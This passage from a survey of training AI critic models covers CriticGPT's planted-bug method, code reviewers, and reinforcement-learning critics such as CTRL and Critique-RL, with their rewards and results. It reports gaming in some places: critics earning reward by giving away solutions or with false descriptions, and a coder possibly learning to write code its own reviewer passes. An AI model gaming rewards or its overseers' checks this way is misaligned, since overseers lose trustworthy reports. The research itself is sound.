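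On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs was right 86.4% of the time. Critic-RM reached 89.6% with merged critiques and 90.5% with the best-graded ones. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 3.7% to 7.3%, a range that combines two comparisons. The gain over the ordinary reward model is 3.7% to 4.7%, or about three to four percentage points. The larger figures come from a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B, a much bigger model that the team prompted as a judge, which scored 84.1%.

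The critiques also seem to have made the scores less dependent on superficial features. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, people wrote most of the better answers and GPT-4 wrote the worse ones, and the two sets used different formats for the final result. When the team gave both sets the same format, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while Critic-RM's fell by less than one percentage point.

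These results all concern verdicts. The filter also checks only whether a critique's score fits the label, so a critique with the right score but a bad reason can pass. For example, given the faulty `open_safe` and a repaired version, a critique that gives the faulty one a 2 for its lack of comments passes as easily as one that gives it a 2 for the hole in the path check. The later refinement might remove the weaker critique, but it relies on the judgement of the model that wrote that critique.

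Some evidence suggests that the critiques themselves improved. Yu and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, use them to correct answers from CriticBench. It reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 67% using critiques from the 70B model before the extra training. Some of that gain may come from the verdicts alone, because a small model that is told which answers are wrong can avoid changing the others. The experiment covered reasoning and code, where an answer is either right or wrong, and nobody checked the individual claims in the critiques.

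### Training on critiques to get a better problem solver

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) has a similar name but a different purpose. It too trains a model on questions, answers and critiques of the answers, but at test time the model only solves new problems. In the paper's tests, models trained on critiques became better at mathematics than models trained to imitate correct solutions. This is evidence that critiques are good training material. But the tests scored only the models' solutions, so they don't show whether the models' own critiques are true or complete.

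Fine-tuning on critiques can improve a model's ability to judge answers much more than its general performance. Lan and colleagues added their critiques to a chat model's ordinary training data. The model's verdict score on CriticBench rose from 38.8 to 71.6, while its average on 18 general benchmarks, which include mathematics problems, rose from 55.2 to 55.4.

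## Training critics on human ratings of their critiques

Training a critic on human ratings can make it better than training it to imitate human critiques, because it can learn to catch errors that the raters would miss themselves. For example, a programmer who would have missed a bug may still recognise that a critique has found it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its output. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, the critic from the file-path example, to critique Python code. It remains the most fully documented case of training a critic this way.

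### Planting bugs

OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. The team updated the critic twice during this work, so the contractors tested many of the bugs against an early version of CriticGPT.

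Suppose ChatGPT wrote a program that averages a shop's sales, and a contractor changes `for row in rows` to `for row in rows[:-1]`, which skips the last sale. Two critiques come back:

> The loop stops one row early, so the last sale never counts. The variable names could be clearer.

> This code may exhaust memory on large inputs. Consider a streaming design with structured error handling.

A rater in a hurry might prefer the advice about memory because it sounds more expert, but the contractor who removed the row knows which critique found the bug.

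When raters don't know of a specific bug in an answer, they respond to the critique's style, struggle to check obscure claims, and miss serious faults that the critique also missed. Many answers without an inserted bug have no serious fault, so ratings of their critiques teach a critic less. McAleese and colleagues found that when two contractors compared the same critiques of poor answers from ChatGPT's training data, they often disagreed about which was better. Contractors agreed significantly more when the code had an inserted bug and came with a description of it. They also agreed more on whether a critique named the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

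The team also trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rated them in place of people, imitating the human evaluation. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters made the reward model worse. The shortage of serious faults in unaltered code could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

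### From ratings to a critic

After planting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on these questions:

- Does it point out the inserted bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick?
- Does it contain a fake problem?
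- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

The paper's token counts imply that contractors wrote their own critiques of about 7,300 answers, and that there were about 22,000 model-written critiques to compare with them. The contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, though they sometimes preferred a model's.

A reward model then learned to predict the overall ranking, not the separate ratings for nitpicks and fake problems, and PPO trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI had told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, but each contractor decided how to weigh false claims against missed bugs. CriticGPT therefore learned an average of the contractors' unwritten judgements about that trade-off.

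### Searching for a longer critique

A critic trained in this way tends to make few claims. To get more out of it, the team added a search that runs whenever the critic reviews an answer. CriticGPT attaches every comment to a quotation from the code, so a program can demand another comment by adding the marker that opens a quotation. The search works as follows:

1. The program adds the marker, and the critic writes four continuations.
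2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending of each, adds the marker again, and has the critic write four continuations of each.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has completed four rounds of writing.

The opening round produces 4 critiques, and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8. The total is 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. From these the program picks the critique with the highest value of

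reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two quoted passages scores 1.5 and one with five passages scores 0.9. If the modifier is 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If it is 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the longer one does. A developer can therefore get longer or shorter critiques by changing the modifier, without retraining the critic.

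The team tried four search settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. Longer critiques caught more of the serious problems but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. The published CriticGPT results use the setting that averages four, except those labelled "RL only", which used no search. The same search also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's, so search could not have replaced the training.

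McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would best help people rate ChatGPT's answers. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting and train a model on each, which was too expensive.

### What contractors preferred

The team tested its critics on inserted bugs, which came from the planting procedure, and on natural bugs. The natural bugs were ChatGPT's own errors, in answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. They are easier for people to find, since a person had already caught each one, and are less severe on average. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. In these comparisons, ChatGPT had the same prompt as CriticGPT but no training as a critic.

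| Test set | Comparison | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | Models over people | More than 80% |
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT over people | 62.8% |
| Natural bugs | CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| Natural bugs | People with CriticGPT over people alone | 60.4% |

Two of these results can be confused because both round to 63%. The paper's abstract gives 63% as how often critiques by models were preferred to those by people, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives it as how often CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ChatGPT's. The paper's margins of error are two to three percentage points at 69% confidence. They would be about twice as wide at the usual 95%, but all three results on natural bugs would still be clearly above 50%.

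Preference is an imprecise measure, but the models also caught far more inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They thought some people could surely beat the models.

By one estimate, training helped as much as using about 30 times as much pretraining compute. The researchers trained models of several sizes, plotted how often each missed an inserted bug, and extended ChatGPT's line until it matched CriticGPT without search. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, which resemble the ones CriticGPT trained on.

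People who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added any. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, so their main contribution was to remove bad claims. Compared with the critiques of people working alone, theirs were much more comprehensive but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs.

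The recheck of "flawless" training answers (24% of flagged answers marked down, against 6% without critiques) also tested how far CriticGPT's training carried over to other tasks, since it had trained only on criticising code and most of these answers weren't code. The team could raise the share of flagged answers marked down further by starting with those whose critiques the reward model scored highest.

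### Where training made the critic worse

Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive on natural bugs than the ChatGPT it was meant to improve on. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to CriticGPT's training, which made it more cautious, so it made fewer false claims but missed more bugs. ChatGPT had also had considerably more training overall. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT without search missed fewer bugs and made fewer false claims.

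The planted bugs probably contributed too. The researchers report that the critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among these bugs. A contractor who wants to hide a bug will change a comparison or drop a row, but is less likely to imitate a misreading of the user's request, which is a mistake models make naturally. Training on such bugs therefore does little to teach a critic to look for misread requests.

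The trained critic still invented bugs. In one sample, a person had written functions to encrypt and decrypt text. CriticGPT correctly flagged that the code ignored the authentication tag, which would reveal whether someone had altered the message. It also flagged the import of the encryption library under the name `Crypto` and gave `Cryptodome` as the preferred name, but `Crypto` is the library's standard name. A reader who doesn't know the library would have trouble telling which criticism to ignore. OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made mistakes in their ratings after reading invented bugs.

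The answers in the training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens, and none required the critic to read several files. The team also didn't investigate bugs spread over many lines of a program. The largest gap is that nobody tested whether better critiques lead to better models. OpenAI wanted critics to help people rate ChatGPT's answers more accurately, and the team assumed that catching more bugs would improve the model trained on those ratings. But a critic that consistently makes the same mistake could skew thousands of ratings in the same direction.

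Planted flaws remain useful for testing models, including outside programming. *Tampered ML* (2026) showed frontier models two proposals for a machine-learning experiment that differed by one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the sound proposal, and they favoured specific detail and conventional practice even where these contained the flaw. The test measured the models' verdicts, and it probably overstates their ability, since a real proposal doesn't come with a corrected copy for comparison.

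### Reviewers that read the whole codebase

Later code reviewers deal with much longer programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (December 2025) that CriticGPT had shaped OpenAI's methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their new reviewer, part of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, can open any file in a project and run the code. This matters because a change can look correct by itself and still break a function in another file.

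Experienced engineers rated the reviewers' comments on recent changes to open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. It improved again after training for code review. OpenAI likewise reports in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that the trained model's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. The company hasn't published the reward used in this training, so it's unclear how much of CriticGPT's method it still uses.

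CriticGPT's team left the balance between missed bugs and false alarms open. Trębacz and colleagues took a side, because programmers stop reading a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment should appear only if it is worth more than it costs:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right. It takes ten minutes to check, saves an hour if it's right, and does fifteen minutes' worth of damage if it's wrong. Its expected value is 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes. A comment about a typo might have a 90% chance of being right but save only five minutes. With the same checking time and damage, its expected value is 4.5 − 10 − 1.5 = −7 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out even though it's very likely right.

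A checker that helps train a code-writing model should catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms do less harm there than in reviews written for people, because no person has to read them. OpenAI therefore uses separate checkers for training and for human-facing reviews. If one checker did both jobs, the code-writing model might learn to write overcautious code to avoid its criticism, which would make the human-facing reviews worse.

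### Evidence from use

Hired raters have trouble judging comments on code they don't maintain. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz described several times when a comment on her own old code seemed wrong, and she found that the reviewer was right only after an hour of digging. A rater with a queue of comments won't spend that hour, and may mark a correct comment as wrong. This is a problem for training on ratings in general, since the reward model learns to reproduce the raters' mistakes.

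OpenAI now also looks at what programmers do with the comments. Programmers propose changes to a project as pull requests, which others review before accepting them. By October 2025 the Codex reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That rate shows many comments were useful, but it doesn't measure how many were correct, because an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or put off fixing a real bug. It also doesn't account for the bugs the reviewer missed.

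The same Codex model writes code and reviews it. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on people's code. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's code. But in a separate test on known bugs, cutting the reviewer's thinking time reduced its performance more on Codex's code than on people's. They also watch for the model learning to write code that its own reviews let through. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by an AI review company, in which 47% said their organisations had AI agents review the code those agents wrote.

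### Known bugs instead of ratings

Some newer critics get their reward without human raters. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) rewards a comment for matching the meaning of a human reviewer's comment, or for leading to a correct fix. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) start from bugs that programmers have already fixed. They trace each fix back to the change that introduced the bug, then train a model to find the bug in that change. One of these bugs made a program hang because it held a lock on a list while waiting for a function that needed the same lock.

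This keeps the main advantage of planting bugs, a known right answer, but the bugs are natural. It also rewards the critic for reporting no bugs when a change has no known bug. The critic then gets full marks for precision and recall, whereas reporting a bug gets it zero for both.

Feng and colleagues began by optimising F1 and got a reviewer that flagged many harmless changes. They switched to a more general formula,

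F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R),

where P is precision, R is recall, and a β below 1 gives precision more weight. They set β to 0.5. RL needs a reward for each individual review, so they approximated this formula by ½P + R. A reviewer that makes four claims and finds one of two known bugs gets ½ × 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.625.

The reward counts recall twice as much as precision, even though it is meant to favour precision, because the approximation depends on the model's starting precision and recall. The weights fit a model whose recall was only about a third of its precision, so it had most to gain from finding more bugs. For the same model, F1 would have weighted recall about eight times as much as precision.

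The trained reviewer matched Claude Opus 4.6 on bugs like those in its training data, where it had started 0.09 behind on F1. On bugs from the codebase of Cognition, one of the two companies that built it, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29. So it still trails on less familiar bugs, though it's much faster and cheaper. The list of known bugs is also incomplete, and the reward counts a real bug as a false alarm if nobody has fixed it yet. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes GitHub's benchmark for code reviewers, which draws its known problems from several sources. This should reduce the difficulty.

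### Prompted reviewers catch up

Developers can now get useful code reviews without a specially trained critic. Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot* describes a reviewer from the company Cursor that improved through changes to its model, prompt, tools and procedure. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the share of its reported bugs that developers fixed rose from 52% to over 70%, while the number it reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. A model decided which bugs had been fixed, and Cursor checked those decisions on its own code by asking the developers who wrote it.

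An early version of Bugbot reviewed each change eight times, with its parts in a different order each time, and discarded any bug that only one pass had found. This removes false alarms but can also discard a real bug that is hard to spot. The largest improvement came when Cursor let the model decide which files to open and which tools to use. This version was too cautious, so the team rewrote the prompt to encourage it to flag anything suspicious. Trębacz and colleagues also adjust their reviewer with instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Prompt instructions like these now largely serve the same purpose as CriticGPT's length modifier.

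OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* (2026) recommended GPT-5.5, a general model, for code review and supplied a prompt for it. GitHub has added an option to its Copilot reviewer that pools the findings of eight agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*). Using different models for the agents raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% on a three-dollar budget, according to 송 (2026) in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*.

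## Training critics on whether their critiques improve the answer

Training a model to give right verdicts doesn't ensure that its critiques help anyone fix the answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, showed this with JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much a judge helps another model produce better answers. They paired ten judges from 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, with eight generators, the models that write the answers. The tasks covered mathematics, code and following instructions. The judges could help in three ways:

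- **Choosing.** The generator writes ten answers, and the judge picks one.
- **Steering.** The generator writes ten versions of the next line, the judge keeps the best five, and they continue like this to the end of the answer.
- **Revising.** The generator writes one answer, the judge scores and criticises it, and the generator revises it, up to nine times. The judge then picks the best version.

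The score for choosing and steering is

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_best − p_greedy),

where p_greedy is the generator's performance when it simply takes the most likely token at every step, p_best is the performance with a perfect judge, and p_judge is the performance with the judge under test. If these are 60%, 80% and 63%, h is 0.15. Revising has no perfect result to compare with. The researchers therefore divided the performance after revising by that of the better of two simpler methods: keeping the greedy answer, or letting the same judge choose among ten independent answers.

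| | Choosing | Steering | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 0.177 | 0.138 | 0.996 |
| Worst judge | −0.149 | −0.100 | 0.941 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |
| No gain | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The better judges chose whole answers about as well as reward models did, but revising answers after a judge's critiques didn't clearly beat both simpler methods on any dataset. Only six of the ten judges could write critiques of single answers. For one of them, SFR-Judge 70B, revising solved 0.951 times as many problems as the better simple method, or about 76 problems where the simple method would solve 80. These ratios don't rank the critiques fairly, because a judge that chooses answers well raises the result its revisions are compared with.

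The prompt let generators reply that no revision was needed, and most revised little. Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 revisions. Some critiques praised faulty answers for being easy to follow. Others criticized the style of correct answers, which sometimes led the generator to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Rewarding the revision

A developer can reward critiques for improving the answer, without anyone having to grade the critiques themselves. For example, a critique of `open_safe` earns 1 if the function rewritten after it refuses to open "/safedir_other/x" and 0 if the function opens it.

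Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, built a critic for code this way and called the method CTRL. The critic and the generator both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Training used 18,820 competitive programming problems that came with tests:

1. The generator writes a program, and the tests run on it.
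2. A template turns the outcome into a hint. For a program that fails some tests, the hint gives an input, the expected output and the actual output. For one that fails them all, it recommends asking for a fresh start. For a correct program, it recommends brief praise.
3. The model writes a critique with the help of the hint, under orders not to mention it. The critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.
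4. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the critic to write such critiques without the hint.
5. In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic writes eight critiques of each program. The generator, whose weights stay fixed, revises the program once for each critique.
6. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and GRPO updates the critic.

The critic never sees test results, either during step 5 or when it is used after training. Because the generator stays fixed, any change in the revisions during training comes from the critic.

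Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but its value network gave unstable estimates of how good a critique was. They suggest that the network was hard to train because a critique's value depends on the whole text, which makes it difficult to determine which parts earned the reward.

### A group of eight critiques

In GRPO, how far training raises or lowers a critique's probability depends on its advantage,

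A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is its reward, μ the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose two of the eight critiques lead to programs that pass. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.433. The two successful critiques each get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and the other six each get −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore makes the successful critiques considerably more likely and the others somewhat less likely.

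Now suppose the program was already correct, and one of the eight critiques leads the generator to break it. The average is 0.875 and σ is 0.331, so the seven harmless critiques each get 0.38 and the harmful one gets −2.65. The critic learns from groups like this to leave working code alone.

A single revision is a noisy test of a critique. If a good critique raises the generator's chance of success from 10% to 40%, it still gets no reward 60% of the time. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a critic trained with five revisions per critique. Using fewer made the critic slightly but consistently worse.

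### Results on programming problems

The main test of CTRL used CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The figures below are percentages of all problems, averaged over five runs, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator.

| Feedback before the revision | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Generator's own critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
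| GPT-4o's critique | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Critic after supervised fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after GRPO | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Critic after GRPO, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The trained critic beat GPT-4o, a stronger model, because its critiques broke fewer than half as many programs, though they also fixed slightly fewer. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the critic found fault too readily, perhaps because, like Shepherd, it had learned from critiques whose writers had information it lacked.

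The critic's verdicts improved mostly during supervised fine-tuning, which raised their F1, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised it slightly, to 69.1. The share of problems solved with the help of the critiques rose only with GRPO, so a benchmark of verdicts alone would have missed nearly all of the gain from reinforcement learning.

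The critic also raised the pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0% when GPT-4o was the generator. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, the critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 32.3% to 33.4%, but critiques from the untrained Qwen model raised it to 35.4%. The benefit of training evidently doesn't extend to every combination of generator and problem.

### Would a second attempt have done as well?

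A generator that fails once may succeed on its next try regardless of the critique, but the comparisons in CTRL don't include a second attempt without feedback. Xie and colleagues also sampled first attempts at temperature 0.7 but used the most likely token at each step of the revisions, which could raise the pass rate by itself.

This can't explain why the trained critic beat the generator's own critiques, because both led to the same kind of revision. But the trained critic might have done better partly because it got the generator to start over. Revisions after its critiques had an average similarity of 0.31 to the original programs, compared with 0.48 after self-critiques, on a scale where identical programs score 1.

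A test of whether critiques improve answers should also account for the compute they use. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that three rounds of criticism and revision take seven calls to a model. A fair comparison would use seven calls to make independent attempts and return the most common answer. In the paper's tests on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, two well-known methods of self-criticism did worse than repeated sampling with equal compute.

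*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar result for small code models. Fresh attempts solved the most problems at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and did about as well as the best alternative at 7 billion. Real test results helped no more than placebo feedback. Showing the two smaller models their own failed program lowered their pass rates by six to seven percentage points compared with fresh attempts.

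*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that adding an explicit critique improved revisions in most settings, especially for the weakest model. That model's score rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on the MATH500 problems and from 0% to 6.67% on a much smaller competition set.

These experiments had models criticise themselves, so they provide little evidence about critics trained to be useful. *Critique-RL* includes a more relevant comparison, on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B. A generator trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems directly was right 56.8% of the time when it wrote twelve solutions and took the most common answer. A generator without that training reached 58.4% with one solution, one critique from a trained critic and one revision. The generators were trained differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but the one with the critic used far fewer attempts.

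### A critic that changes with the agent

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ECHO, a method that trains an agent and its critic together. The agents shop on a simulated website, do chores in a text-based household, run virtual experiments or search for information. After the agent makes an attempt, an official scorer grades it. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight pieces of advice. The agent then makes one new attempt for each piece of advice, and GRPO updates both models.

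With scores running from 0 to 1, the critic's reward is

ln[(1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1)],

where s₀ is the score before the advice and s₁ the score after it. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. This encourages the critic to look for the last small faults in a good attempt. The eight pieces of advice all concern the same attempt, so s₀ drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. In effect the critic earns its reward for the final score, with differences near the top counting for more.

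Li and colleagues tested whether the advice mattered by comparing new attempts made with it to the same number made without it. Late in training, new attempts in the shop scored an average of 7.5 points higher than the first attempt with advice, and 0.2 points higher without it. In the virtual experiments, the gains were 3.8 and 0.3 points.

The agent was therefore responding to what the critic wrote. But repeated attempts can't be expected to raise the *average* score, since each is another draw from the same model. Repeated sampling helps because you can pick the best or most common result, which this comparison didn't do. The critic's prompt also included the official score and the scoring rules, and the agent might also have improved if it had been given those directly.

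Li and colleagues argue that a critic must keep learning because the agent's mistakes change. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label the advice given on the shopping task. The share that was general fell from 62% early in training to 9% late in training, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. When the team froze the critic, the agent did worse on every task.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Shop | Household | Experiments | Search |
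|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Critic that keeps learning | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

A frozen critic was worse than no critic for the household tasks and experiments, but with a 7-billion-parameter agent it was worse only for the experiments. The team seems to have frozen the critic from the start, in which case it never learned the tasks. A fairer test of staleness would be to train a critic alongside an early version of the agent and freeze it later.

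ECHO's critics write feedback that is closer to coaching than to criticism of an answer. Their instructions allow only one or two general suggestions and forbid references to details of the attempt, so the feedback would contain few claims about the attempt that a reader could check.

### Verdicts first, usefulness later

Rewarding a critic only for the results of revision can leave it poor at judging whether the original answer is right. *Critique-RL* tried several such rewards on school mathematics problems. When the reward was for a correct final answer, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the generator to keep its original answer. When the reward favoured turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic became too aggressive and led the generator to change more right answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and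 worse at judging the other.

The remedy in *Critique-RL* is to train in two stages. The critic first earns its reward for correctly judging whether an answer is right. It then earns it mainly for successful revisions, with a smaller reward for right verdicts and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The generator stays fixed throughout. With a 3-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems, the results were:

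| Critic's training | Final answers correct | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Without the first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Without the second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| No verdict reward or drift penalty in the second stage | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Both stages helped, though skipping the first lowered final-answer accuracy by only one percentage point on this dataset, compared with nearly three on AQuA, another set of problems.

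*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to interactive web pages. In its method, WebLoop, one model writes a page, criticises it and revises it. As critic, the model reads the page's code and list of requirements, marks each requirement as met or unmet, and proposes a fix for each unmet one. A browser tests the page, but the critic doesn't see the results.

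The reward for verdicts is balanced accuracy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1: D = a_fail + a_pass − 1, where a_fail is the share of unmet requirements that the critic catches and a_pass is the share of met requirements that it passes. Suppose a page meets four requirements and fails two. A critic that catches one of the two unmet requirements and passes three of the four met ones gets 0.5 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.25, while a critic that marks every requirement as unmet gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

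The reward for usefulness, H, is the average score of three revisions minus the draft's score. The critic's reward is D alone for the first 15 updates and H + 0.2D after that. Meng and colleagues compared this schedule with simpler ones on two benchmarks, using Qwen3.5-9B.

| Critic's reward | WebRise, draft → revision | WebGen-Bench, draft → revision |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 35.6 → 40.0 | 22.6 → 26.7 |
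| Verdicts only | 36.9 → 40.5 | 26.6 → 33.2 |
| Usefulness only | 34.3 → 38.0 | 22.7 → 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 → 39.5 | 29.1 → 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 39.1 → 41.5 | 34.2 → 38.9 |

The staged reward produced the best final pages on both benchmarks. The researchers conclude that a critic should learn to diagnose reliably before it learns to be useful. But the same model also writes the drafts, and with the staged reward its drafts were already the best. Its revisions added 2.4 points on WebRise, less than the 4.4 points that revision added without any critique. The usefulness-only reward led to larger gains from revision than the staged reward on both benchmarks, though its drafts were weaker and had more to fix.

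The experiment is therefore good evidence that the staged reward works for training the whole system, but weaker evidence that it produces better critiques. Meng and colleagues partly address this weakness by pairing generators and critics from different points in training. With any given generator, critiques from later critics led to better pages. *Critique-RL* tests the critic more cleanly because its generator is fixed.

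### A critique that gives away the answer

A critic can earn its reward by solving the problem itself, leaving the generator little to do except write the code. In one CodeContests problem, the program is told only whether each pair of neighbouring numbers in a circle is equal, and it must decide whether such a circle could exist. CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, but the trained critic's suggestions give a complete method, which is to group the numbers that must be equal and then check whether any two that must differ are in the same group.

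A higher pass rate is enough for a developer who only wants better programs, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the critic has become better at finding faults. Training on 18,820 practice problems may have made it a better programmer as well as a better reviewer. In simple tasks, finding a fault can't be separated from correcting it, because a critique such as "Digit 6 should be 4" does both.

The critic can also help even when it misdescribes the fault. In another task, the program must check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The program under review instead added up elements according to how many sections of the list contained them. CTRL's critic wrongly wrote that the program checked whether each number was odd or even to match its position. It then suggested checking directly that the numbers at odd positions are odd. That advice restates the task, but following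 it would fix the program and earn the full reward.

*Critique-RL* checks whether critiques that lead to a corrected answer are themselves sound. GPT-4o, given the correct solutions, examined 600 critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. It found the verdict correct in 96.2% of them and rated 93.3% as high quality. The sample left out critiques that failed and critiques of correct answers, where false claims are probably more common.

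*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a filter for the same problem. A critique enters the training data only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. This filter would probably remove a critique that said nothing about the answer, but it might let through the critique of the odd-number program, which is relevant and useful despite its false description.

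### A true critique that the generator can't use

The reward for a good critique can also be too low. Meng and colleagues show a page on which a control did nothing because the code never connected it to its function. Two critiques correctly identified the fault and recommended adding the connection. From one of these critiques, the generator wrote a revision that left out the connection and failed, and another that added it and passed. With a single revision per critique, the reward could have depended entirely on which of these the generator wrote.

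Judging a critique by several revisions reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help when the generator is too weak to carry out good advice. The critic then learns to leave out true criticisms that a better programmer could use. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* treats this as desirable, on the grounds that feedback should suit the model that receives it. Its method trains each critic for one generator and updates the two in turn, so the advice becomes more demanding as the generator improves. A critic trained this way may be a poor choice for human readers, who can act on different criticisms than the generator can.

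Incomplete tests have a similar effect. If the tests for `open_safe` cover similarly named folders but not links, a critique that identifies both flaws gets no more reward than one that identifies only the folder flaw. The reward encourages the critic to focus on flaws that the tests already detect, which developers least need it to find.

The reward also needs to account for whether the first answer was right. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains the model that receives the criticism, points out that a reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish a corrected error from an answer that was right all along. Such a reward also treats a model that abandons a right answer under criticism the same as one that never found it. *ReCrit* gives each of these four outcomes its own reward. CTRL needs this less because it compares critiques of the same program, so the first answer is equally right or wrong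 for all of them.

### When nothing can check the revision

*Critique-RL* tried its method on summaries of news articles. Summaries have no tests or answer key to check them against, so a reward model scored them instead. The average score was 19.69 for the first summaries, 19.94 after critiques from an untrained critic and 20.81 after critiques from the trained one. Training also brought the critic's own scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, closer to the reward model's, and the average error fell from 2.77 to 0.98.

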